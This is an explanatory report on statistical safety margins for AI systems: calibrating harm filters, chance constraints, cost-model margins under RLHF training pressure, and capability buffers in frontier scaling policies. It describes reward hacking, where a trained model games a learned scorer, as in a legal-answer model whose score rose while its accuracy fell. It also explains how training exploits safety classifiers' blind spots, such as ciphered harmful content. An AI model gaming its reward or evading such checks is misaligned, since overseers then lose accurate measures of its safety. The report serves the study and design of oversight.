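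Recalibrating after a shift restores the guarantee, but it can't make a poor detector useful. When attackers kept the corrupted value from appearing word for word in the text the agent read, the detector did worse than chance. After recalibration, violations fell to 0.04%, but the system changed or blocked 84% of the harmless fields.

Updating a model also breaks exchangeability, particularly if the new version is more capable or was rewarded in training for low scores from the same filter. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, point out that each update can change both the scores and the chance of failure at a given score, so a calibration done before the update doesn't apply after it. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing each updated classifier, collecting a fresh calibration set, and recalculating the threshold before deployment. A company that updated its filter every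 week and calibrated it on 999 new examples each time would have to label about 52,000 a year.

Khosravi and Huo propose a method that continues through updates. Their example is a hospital whose contract says that no more than 5% of the answers its chatbot releases may fail an automatic check. An adaptive method that keeps the long-run average at 5% could still allow a cluster of failures in the first week, which would already break the contract. Their method is easiest to understand as a bet that a given threshold is safe. Starting with a stake of 1, the bettor might multiply it by 1.025 whenever an answer passes the check and by 0.525 whenever one fails. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A threshold that takes it to 20 therefore passes, which requires 122 successes in a row, or 148 successes if there is one failure. (The real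 method tests 15 thresholds at once and so demands a higher figure.)

The bound holds at every moment, not only on average over time, but it adds an allowance to the 5% limit, and this allowance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released. The bound also assumes that the safety of an approved threshold changes only slowly, and a major update could break that assumption. The hospital also needs a check that can grade every answer. Dosage rules can grade a medical chatbot's answers, but no comparable rule can determine whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

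### Allowing for error in the estimates

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, make a system choose its actions under a chance constraint, a rule that the probability of breaking a safety requirement must stay below a level set by the user. A classifier judges whether an action is safe. Because they don't trust the classifier, they use separate labelled examples, called internal test data, to estimate how often an action is unsafe for each verdict the classifier gives. If 40 of 10,000 actions the classifier labels safe are actually unsafe, the estimate is 0.4%.

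The share of released answers that are harmful is different from a filter's miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests it lets through. If only 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, a filter with a 1% miss rate lets through one harmful request in about 10 million requests. A 1% limit on the share of released answers that are harmful would be 100,000 times looser. Readers comparing two companies' "1%" limits need to know which rate each limit applies to.

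Kim and colleagues also use the internal test data to train the classifier, which makes the results on those data look too good. They compensate with a stricter statistical test and prove that the constraint holds under certain conditions. They report up to 140 times better safety than earlier methods at similar performance, though in one of their three application areas the largest improvement was threefold. They also find that the trade-off between safety and performance improves predictably as the amount of test data grows.

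A system that acts many times needs a limit for the whole sequence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole task, because each step depends on the ones before it. Even if the steps were independent, a 1% chance of failure at each of 50 steps would give a 39% chance of at least one failure. A developer can instead calibrate on whole tasks, counting a task as failed if any step fails, but each task then provides only one calibration example.

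Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the permitted failure probability between steps and subtract an allowance for errors in the estimates. Their system tracks risks from three sources, an AI system's data, hardware and model, and intervenes when a risk is likely to exceed its budget. Let δ be the permitted chance that any of the three exceeds its budget within the next T steps. If the developer divides δ equally, the estimated probability for each source at each step must satisfy

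estimated probability ≤ δ/(3T) − ε_cal

where ε_cal is the most by which the estimate may fall short of the true probability. With a δ of 1% and 10 steps, each share is 0.01/30, or about 0.033%. If ε_cal is 0.02%, the system has to intervene as soon as an estimate rises above 0.013%.

This is a safety margin on a probability, and its size depends directly on the predictor's accuracy. If ε_cal is larger than 0.033%, the predictor is too inaccurate for any estimate to be low enough. For the same 1% guarantee over a year of daily steps, each share falls to about 1 in 110,000, and ε_cal must be smaller still.

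Banerjee and Raju write that a developer must establish the calibration separately for each deployment. It is unclear how a developer could do this, because in their model nobody can directly observe the three risks. Even if someone could, showing with 95% confidence that a probability is below 1 in 110,000 would take about 330,000 independent test cases without a failure.

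## How much margin does a learned predictor need when training pushes against it?

A calibrated threshold works only while future outputs resemble the labelled examples, and training is meant to change the outputs. Training favours answers that the cost model scores as harmless, including harmful ones that it scores wrongly. The margin therefore has to cover the cost model's errors on the favoured answers, which can be much larger than its errors on ordinary answers. How much larger depends on how hard the developer trains and how often the cost model makes extreme mistakes.

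### Two ways to tighten a constraint

In constrained training, a developer maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. Safe RLHF and most methods that build on it turn the limit into a price. They maximise

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

and adjust λ as training goes on. The price λ rises while the average cost is above d and falls towards zero once it is below, so the developer needn't decide in advance how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth.

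Developers also limit how far the trained model may drift from the original, and they usually measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the original rarely gave.

The cost in the formula is only a prediction. If the cost model underestimates harm by b on average, a chatbot trained to an average predicted cost of d has a true average of d + b. The simplest margin replaces d with d − m, which is enough if b is at most m. Dai and colleagues' threshold of −3 is a margin of this kind.

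The alternative to a fixed margin is a pessimistic estimate of the cost, such as the prediction plus k standard deviations. Suppose the limit is 0, k is 3, and two answers both have a predicted cost of −2. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and 1 for the second, their pessimistic costs are −0.5 and +1, so only the first passes. A fixed margin of 2 would pass both. The pessimistic estimate is better only if the standard deviation is large wherever the prediction error is large.

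### Margins that shrink with data

Robotics researchers use pessimistic estimates for safe exploration, in which a machine has to find a limit without crossing it. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, consider limits that are straight lines in unknown positions. Their algorithm takes noisy measurements near its current point, estimates the lines, and moves only to points that would be safe for every set of lines consistent with the data. The margin shrinks as measurements accumulate and grows with distance from the measured points. To keep the chance of any violation in T steps below δ, the algorithm allows each step a chance of δ/T.

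The number of measurements needed for this kind of safety grows with the cube of the number of variables. Fereydounian, Shen and colleagues (2020) reduced this to the square in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*, which for ten variables means roughly a tenth as many measurements.

For limits of other shapes, researchers often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every point. The standard deviation is small near measured points and large elsewhere. Usmanova and colleagues note that current methods of this kind work poorly with many variables, which is discouraging for language models.

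A safe fallback also helps. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds the safety penalty accumulated so far to a pessimistic estimate of the penalty from finishing under a policy already known to be safe. It switches to that policy before the total exceeds the limit. A chatbot can usually fall back on refusing, but an agent halfway through moving a company's data may have no safe way to stop.

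### A learned physical limit with factors of 1.25 and 1.5

Lee, Wang and colleagues combined a pessimistic estimate with a traditional safety factor in *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* (2021). When manufacturers join two sections of a carbon-fibre fuselage, ten hydraulic actuators push a section into the right shape, and too much force can damage it. The researchers wanted to learn how the forces change the shape while avoiding damage, and they used a simulation in place of a real fuselage.

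A standard formula combines the stresses into one number, and the material fails when that number reaches 1. Lee and colleagues used a safety factor of 1.25, so they counted any value of 0.8 or more as a failure. A Gaussian process predicted the number for each new combination of forces, and the algorithm tried only combinations whose prediction plus β standard deviations was below 0.8.

They chose β based on the number of trials. To keep the chance of any failure in 20 trials below 0.1%, they allowed each trial a 1 in 20,000 chance of failure, which requires a β of about 3.9. The same limit would require a β of only 3.1 for a single trial and 6.0 for a million. They then repeated the experiment with a safety factor of 1.5. The table shows the average number of failures per 20-trial run, over ten runs.

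| How the algorithm chose the next trial | Factor 1.25 | Factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With the pessimistic limit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| At random | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Where the prediction was most uncertain | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Where a trial would reduce uncertainty most | 3.8 | 7.9 |

The first method failed in five of 200 trials under the wider factor, up from one in 200, because the researchers counted failures against a stricter limit. Raising the factor to 1.5 lowered that limit from 0.8 to about 0.67, so a trial that reached 0.7 was a success under one factor and a failure under the other, although the material was equally far from breaking. Because the counts use the tightened limit and not the breaking point of 1, they can't show whether the wider factor prevented any damage. They are also small. The average error in predicting the fuselage's shape rose from 2.8 to 3.7 microinches under the wider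 factor, presumably because the algorithm had less room to explore.

More worryingly, the method missed its own target. With a β of 3.9, only one run in 1,000 should have included a failure, but failures occurred in one of ten runs with the smaller factor and four of ten with the larger. If the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates had been accurate, the chance of even one such run in ten would have been about 1%. The model had only 20 initial measurements to learn the effect of ten forces, so its standard deviations were probably too small.

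With the smaller factor, the two methods that selected informative trials failed about ten times as often as random selection. Both chose trials where the predictor was most uncertain, and many failures occurred there, even though neither method was selecting for failure.

### Overestimating danger on purpose

A developer can also train the predictor to be too cautious. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) did this for simulated robots that receive no warning before a failure. Its "safety critic" estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure, and training raises the estimate for actions the robot currently favours, relative to actions in its recorded experience. The robot draws 100 possible actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate.

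They prove that after each update, with high probability, the chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ is sampling error, and Δ is the average overestimate, which serves as the margin. The last term is the extra risk from changing the robot's behaviour, where δ is the largest KL divergence allowed in one update, γ is the weight on future events, and ε is the most that the new behaviour can change the risk in any state. Because δ is under a square root, quadrupling it doubles the overestimate needed to cover this extra risk.

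On five simulated tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, at similar or better reward. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, when the critic had too little data to be accurate. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

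### Safe RLHF and its successors

Safe RLHF puts a fixed margin on the average cost. The high-confidence method that Chittepu and colleagues published in 2025 adds a pessimistic term to the constraint during training:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

K depends on the sample size and the required confidence. The researchers also inflate it because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, and some will look safe by luck. For example, with batches of 64 answers, a final test on 4,000, and 90% confidence, their formula gives a K of about 0.69, compared with 0.16 for one batch without the inflation. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the margin grows from 1.6 to 6.9.

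In a test of five limits, from 0 to −12, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest and the pessimistic version met all five, though with only one run for each. In a separate experiment, none of 30 runs produced an unsafe model. That can show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, which is also the method's guaranteed maximum. The extra caution did not make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and rated the pessimistic version more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF more helpful in 30%.

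The average cost can still be low when a few answers are very harmful. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting model's, percentile by percentile. It tests seven ways of weighting the percentiles, one of which counts only the highest-cost answers. The cost model scored answers to ordinary test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared answers to a separate set of adversarial prompts.

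| Model | Safe according to the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| All percentiles equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Only the costliest answers | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| One high percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |

According to the cost model, counting only the answers with the highest predicted costs cut the unsafe share from 7% to 3%. The outside judge found a much smaller advantage, 29% to 25%. It preferred the version that the cost model scored lowest by a wider margin, 40% to 32%. The prompts differed and the results varied a lot between runs, so this doesn't prove that training exploited the cost model, but it is a reason not to grade a model with the predictor used to train it.

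Three of the seven versions, including the one that counts only the highest-cost answers, were less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, and the others were about as helpful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) even reports better results for Safe RLHF than for training without a constraint, with a reward of 4.05 against 2.78 and a cost of −2.97 against −0.57. A constraint can't raise the highest possible reward, so the unconstrained run must have fallen short of it. The paper's explanation is that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in language, whereas a robot that moves faster has more collisions. If so, a moderate margin may reduce helpfulness only slightly on most prompts but a lot on the few where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

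Developers can also apply the trade-off while the model writes an answer, without retraining it, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). But this method still searches for answers that score well, because it uses a learned predictor's scores to choose words.

### Why the safest-looking answer is usually underestimated

Selecting answers by their predicted cost creates a bias even if the predictor has none. Suppose n answers are equally harmful, so they have the same true cost, and the cost model's errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If the developer picks the answer with the lowest predicted cost, it will be the one whose cost the model underestimated most. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect "the optimizer's curse" in 2006.

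The probability that all n underestimates are below x standard deviations (σ) is Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below that point. The largest underestimate therefore averages about 1.5σ for 10 answers, 2.5σ for 100, 3.9σ for 10,000 and 4.9σ for a million. This average never exceeds σ√(2 ln n), so it grows slowly.

In the chatbot example, the best scoring model has a σ of 0.05 and a margin of 0.15. It underestimates the harm of the safest-looking of 100 equally harmful answers by 0.125 on average, which the margin just covers. With 10,000 answers, the average underestimate rises to 0.19, so the margin is typically too small even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

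Real answers differ in their true cost, so some of the apparent improvement in safety is genuine. If true costs also follow a normal curve, with standard deviation s, the share of the apparent improvement that comes from error is σ²/(σ² + s²). When s is twice σ, this share is one fifth, so an answer predicted to be 10 points safer than average is really about 8 points safer. With normal errors, selecting for low predicted cost still makes the answers safer, but by less than predicted.

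Only error that varies between answers calls for a margin that grows with training pressure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection can't exploit a constant error. In a cost constraint, a constant error does matter, because it moves every answer closer to the limit or further away. But it stays the same size however hard the developer trains, so a fixed margin can cover it.

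### When errors have heavy tails

The slow growth depends on the errors following a normal curve. An error distribution has a heavy tail if extreme errors are much more common than a normal curve implies. The table shows the average underestimate of the safest-looking answer for three distributions with the same standard deviation σ. The Laplace distribution has a moderately heavy tail. The last column uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in whose tail an error twice as large is only about eight times as rare.

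| Number of equally harmful answers | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.2σ | 3.6σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 6.4σ | 17σ |
| 1 million | 4.9σ | 9.7σ | 81σ |

The differences are modest for 100 answers but very large for a million. A developer who tested the cost model on a few hundred answers could easily mistake one distribution for another. If errors are normal, a margin of 6σ is enough for about 50 million equally harmful answers before the chance that any gets through reaches 5%, but if they follow the Student's t distribution, it is enough for only about 54 answers.

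Limiting the KL divergence from the original model doesn't solve this. Under the Student's t distribution, the predictor underestimates harm by at least 1,000σ for about 1 answer in 5 billion. Training the model to give such answers 1% of the time produces a divergence of only about 0.17. This lowers the average predicted harm by at least 10σ, so the other 99% of answers can each be about 10σ more harmful and the average still meets the limit. If the underestimates are at least a million σ instead, the average drops by at least 10,000σ and the divergence rises only to about 0.37. With normal errors, lowering the average by even 10σ would require a divergence of at least 50.

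Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, the model being trained can reach an arbitrarily high predicted reward within any limit on KL divergence from the starting model and still be no better than that model.

A developer can remove the most extreme cases by capping the scores. If no answer can count as more than 5σ safer than average, giving answers at that limit 1% of the time lowers the average score by at most 0.05σ. A cap doesn't help with a blind spot that makes a dangerous answer look ordinary, such as a dangerous recipe written in a cipher that the scoring model can't read.

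### How trained predictors hold up

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

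When the developer picks the best-scoring of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.2 for 10,000 answers. For this method, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with x(α − βx), where x is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at x = α/(2β) and returns to zero at x = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

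More data delays the decline, but not by much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model. The best gold score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theory, the divergence should grow only with that logarithm. By these rules, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons supports about twice the divergence and about 40% more improvement. They selected and reweighted existing answers, and have not yet tested the law with human judges or full training.

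Where a predictor makes errors matters as well as how large they are. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that misranks the very best answers looks acceptable under light optimisation, but results collapse as optimisation increases. One that ranks only the top 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate divergence, even if it misjudges everything else. By analogy, a cost model most needs to be accurate on answers that score as both helpful and harmless, because training favours those.

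Newer systems still have the problem. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer legal questions with a learned score as its reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly and only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

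True quality doesn't always decline under this pressure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the predictor's errors. Most of this evidence also concerns reward models, but developers train cost models on the same kind of comparisons, so there is little reason to expect cost models to be more reliable. Their errors also allow harm rather than just lowering quality.

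### What ensembles and retraining achieve

One defence is to train several predictors and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules from earlier work for combining reward scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. For a cost model, the developer would take the highest cost or add a multiple of the variance to the average.

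These rules help only as far as the predictors make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that J predictors with an average correlation of ρ between their errors are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number are worth only two. In one of their tests, four predictors were worth about 1.5, which reduces the standard deviation of the error, and so the margin, by about 18%. If all of the predictors share a blind spot, they agree with one another and the variance gives no warning. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such a shared error from the predictors' scores alone.

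They also tested selection on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Choosing the best of 32 answers with five predictors instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and made the chosen answers' scores less inflated. No way of combining the five was clearly better than a plain average at picking correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab derive a margin for selection that doesn't assume a normal curve, only a known variance and a largest possible error c. For n answers and a chance δ of being wrong, it is

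σ√(2 ln(n/δ)) + (c/3) × ln(n/δ)

With a σ of 0.05, 100 answers, a δ of 5% and errors of up to 1, the first term is 0.19 and the second is 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is needed because the tail of the error distribution is unknown, and it makes the margin unusable. In the paper's test on real data, the guarantee was correct but too loose to be informative. The test used 80 pairs of answers to estimate the variance and would have needed about 100,000.

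Developers can also collect new human judgements on the trained model's answers and retrain the predictor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows the decline but that each round helps less than the one before. New labels correct the mistakes that training has already exposed, but further training can expose others.

### How the margin should grow

For normal errors, it is possible to calculate how much margin a given amount of training requires. In their proof for rewards, Aouad and colleagues use an inequality that applies equally well to a cost model's errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors on the starting model's answers, and let K now be the trained model's KL divergence from that model. For any positive number t, training can raise the average underestimate by at most

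K/t + tσ²/2

The smallest value of this expression is σ√(2K), when t = √(2K)/σ. If the cost model already underestimated the starting model's answers by b on average, the true average cost stays within d as long as

average predicted cost ≤ d − b − σ√(2K)

The term b is the fixed part of the margin, and the last term grows with training. The table leaves b out.

| KL divergence K | Margin for selection | Similar to picking the best-scoring of |
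|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2σ | 19 answers |
| 8 | 4σ | 8,100 answers |
| 18 | 6σ | 180 million answers |

A fixed margin m is therefore enough up to a divergence of m²/(2σ²). If the errors of Dai and colleagues' cost model were normal with a standard deviation of 1, their margin of 3 would be enough up to a divergence of 4.5. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be enough only up to about 1.1. These figures assume the worst case, in which all of the divergence comes from exploiting errors. With heavy-tailed errors, no such formula exists and the margin could be far too small.

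The developer has to measure the divergence K over whole answers. In *Better Call Reward*, the logged divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. A divergence that small over whole answers could have changed accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points from its starting value, so the log probably shows an average per token. Over a 300-token answer, that adds up to about 2, which requires a margin of 2σ instead of 0.1σ.

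The developer also has to measure K from the model whose answers it used to measure the errors. If it instead measures each round of training from the previous round's model, K looks small every time while the total divergence keeps growing. A fixed margin can be enough if the developer caps extreme scores, sets a limit on the total K in advance, and stops training at that limit. To train further against the same cost model, the developer needs to widen the margin or measure the errors again on the model's current answers.

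## How quickly does capability growth use up a margin?

A margin on capability shrinks as developers improve their models between assessments, so a model that was well below a limit in January may be past it by autumn. Anthropic published the clearest numerical scheme for this in its first scaling policy, in September 2023. It has since dropped part of the scheme, but the numbers are enough to calculate how long such a margin lasts.

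### Tests at 4x and a buffer of 6x

Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, including during a training run. It also aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the level of concern. The buffer was larger than the test interval so that training could continue safely while the tests ran.

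Suppose real danger begins at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99, just below the alarm, and next tests it at 396. The second test sets off the alarm, but only a factor of about 1.5 of the buffer is left.

If effective compute multiplies by G each year, it takes 12 × ln f / ln G months to grow by a factor of f. The table's annual growth rates of 9x and 81x come from Anthropic's 2026 policy, which uses them to illustrate a normal year and a year at double speed. The 35x rate is Anthropic's rough estimate for 2018 to 2024. It is the product of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for post-training, which covers improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

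| Growth per year | Time to grow 4x | Time to grow 6x | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 35x | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 81x | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

Testing takes up part of the time left. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment, which would leave about five weeks to put safeguards in place at growth of 9x a year, eleven days at 35x, and three days at 81x.

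Usually there would be more time than this. A model could pass the alarm level at any point between two tests, and on average (on a logarithmic scale) it would be twofold past the alarm at the next test. That leaves a factor of three, which growth of 9x a year would use up in six months. But a developer that relies on the average will sometimes have less time than it planned for, and it won't know in advance which model this will happen with.

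The 2.2 months are the time available if training continues, but a developer can also pause it. Under the 2023 policy, if a model triggered the warning test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was in fact close to the limit, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it had already passed the limit, Anthropic would lock down access to the model and consider deleting it.

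Pausing doesn't help as much with a model that customers already use, because outsiders can keep finding better prompts and tools for it. If such a model turned out to be able to pass the tests, Anthropic planned to stop offering it to new customers. The company expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

The sixfold figure was also an upper limit. If a test turned out to have given more than a sixfold buffer, and the model wasn't close to dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests and continue training. That requires distinguishing a sixfold buffer from a tenfold one, which the company later admitted it could not do.

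### A buffer equal to the interval, and then no buffer

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had similar numbers, but its margin was no larger than the gap between tests. DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its alarms were meant to go off before a model came within one of those intervals of a critical level. In the worst case, a model just short of the alarm at one test would reach the critical level by the next, leaving DeepMind no time to respond. On average, effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 to reach the critical level, which would take 4.9 months if it grew 9x a year. DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment if safeguards weren't ready, but by then the model might already have the dangerous ability.

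Critics noted that DeepMind only aimed to test this often and hadn't committed to it. They added that OpenAI had promised tests at every doubling, and that the wider the gap between tests, the more a developer relies on capabilities growing smoothly. With a sixfold buffer, testing at every doubling leaves a factor of three in the worst case, which lasts six months at 9x growth a year, compared with 2.2 months when testing at every fourfold increase. Anthropic's 2023 policy had suggested that more dangerous levels might need tests at every doubling.

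From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The time limit had previously been three months. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and found that the three-month deadline made teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing. It also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

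The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely accessible post-training methods made surprising advances. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. When a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

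This argument had to cover more growth than the old one. The company estimates that post-training improves models threefold a year, or 1.73 times in six months. If the fourfold trigger counts only the gains from the main training run, a model can improve by up to 4 × 1.73, or 6.9 times, before either trigger requires an assessment, which is more than the old buffer. With a three-month limit, the maximum would have been 5.3 times, just within the old buffer.

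Critics objected that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model needed a full assessment but set no firm date for finishing one, and that it replaced numbers with judgements outsiders couldn't verify. The size of the margin depends on forecasts of how models will do at the next round of tests, and the policy required only informal forecasts.

### What the buffer has to cover

A sixfold buffer with tests at every fourfold increase covers growth and nothing else. A developer also has to allow for the elicitation gap and for errors in measurement. If the buffer is a ratio, the allowances multiply:

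buffer ≥ G^((t + r)/12) × E × M

Here G is growth per year, t is the number of months between tests, and r is the number of months needed to complete the tests and put safeguards in place. E is the elicitation gap as a ratio. If E is 2, determined users can get as much out of the model as the developer's testers would get out of one with twice the effective compute. M is the largest factor by which the measurement may be too low for other reasons.

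Suppose E is 2, M is 1.5, and testing and safeguards take three months in all. The table shows the buffer the developer needs.

| Months between tests | Growth of 9x a year | 35x a year | 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16x | 43x | 81x |
| 3 | 9x | 18x | 27x |
| 1 | 6.2x | 9.8x | 13x |

With these assumptions, a sixfold buffer is too small in all nine cases. At 81x a year, even continuous testing would require a ninefold buffer, because capability triples during the three months it takes to respond. Preparing safeguards a month faster reduces the buffer by the same factor as shortening the test interval by a month. Once a developer tests every month, it has more to gain from preparing safeguards early than from testing more often.

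The elicitation gap is hard to state as a number. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if somebody could make it so with post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. This gave testers a definite budget to match, but the company later replaced it with the effort it expects from realistic attackers. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic conceded that it could not guarantee that testing draws out everything a model can do, and it saw no clear line between trying extremely hard to draw out an ability and training the model to have it. E therefore depends on how large a budget the developer expects an attacker to have.

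Independent measurement errors may partly cancel, but the elicitation gap can only make measured capability too low, since testers can't get more out of a model than it can do. The developer should therefore include the whole gap in the margin.

The rule also gives a way to judge Anthropic's choice of fewer but better tests. Testing every six months instead of every three raises the required margin by a factor of 1.7 at 9x growth a year. If E and M together come to 3, better tests would have to bring them down to about 1.7 to make up for the longer interval. At 81x, the required margin rises by a factor of 3, so the tests would have to be perfect. But the six-month limit was meant for post-training improvements, which Anthropic put at 3x a year, and at that rate the margin has to rise by a factor of only 1.3. The choice was reasonable on Anthropic's own estimate, though that estimate was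 informal.

### How fast models are improving

The best-known measure of growth is METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the figures in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

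At this rate, even a seemingly generous margin lasts only a few months. In the earlier example based on METR's sample policy, the developer left a margin of 1.6 below the eight-hour cyberattack tier to allow for errors in its tests. Growth alone would use up that margin in 2.4 months. A developer that tests every six months would need a further factor of 3.2 to allow for growth between tests, so it would have to act at about 1.6 hours. METR raised its sample limit for AI research from eight hours to 40, but growth would cover that increase in only about eight months.

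These figures cover tasks whose answers testers can check. Faisal reports that the same models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. A developer worried about such an ability may have more time than the time horizon suggests, but it can measure that extra time less well. Long tasks are also harder to measure, because test suites contain few of them and testers often estimate how long a person would take instead of timing one. So M tends to grow as models improve.

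Growth also seems to be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the remaining figures. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

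The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

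This much uncertainty about speed greatly affects the buffer because speed is in the exponent. Suppose the normal rate is 9x a year, tests are six months apart, and a response takes three months. Over those nine months, capability grows 8.5-fold at 1.3 times the normal speed and 140-fold at three times the normal speed. A developer that measured E and M perfectly would still not know whether it needed a buffer of 8.5 or 140.

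The uncertainty also matters for Anthropic's AI research threshold, which is a doubling of the normal rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. If 1.97 counted as below the threshold, the threshold had no margin. The upper end of METR's later interval, 2.8, is about 1.5 times its central estimate, so a developer that wanted to be fairly sure of acting before the true figure reached 2 would have to act when the measured figure was 1.4.

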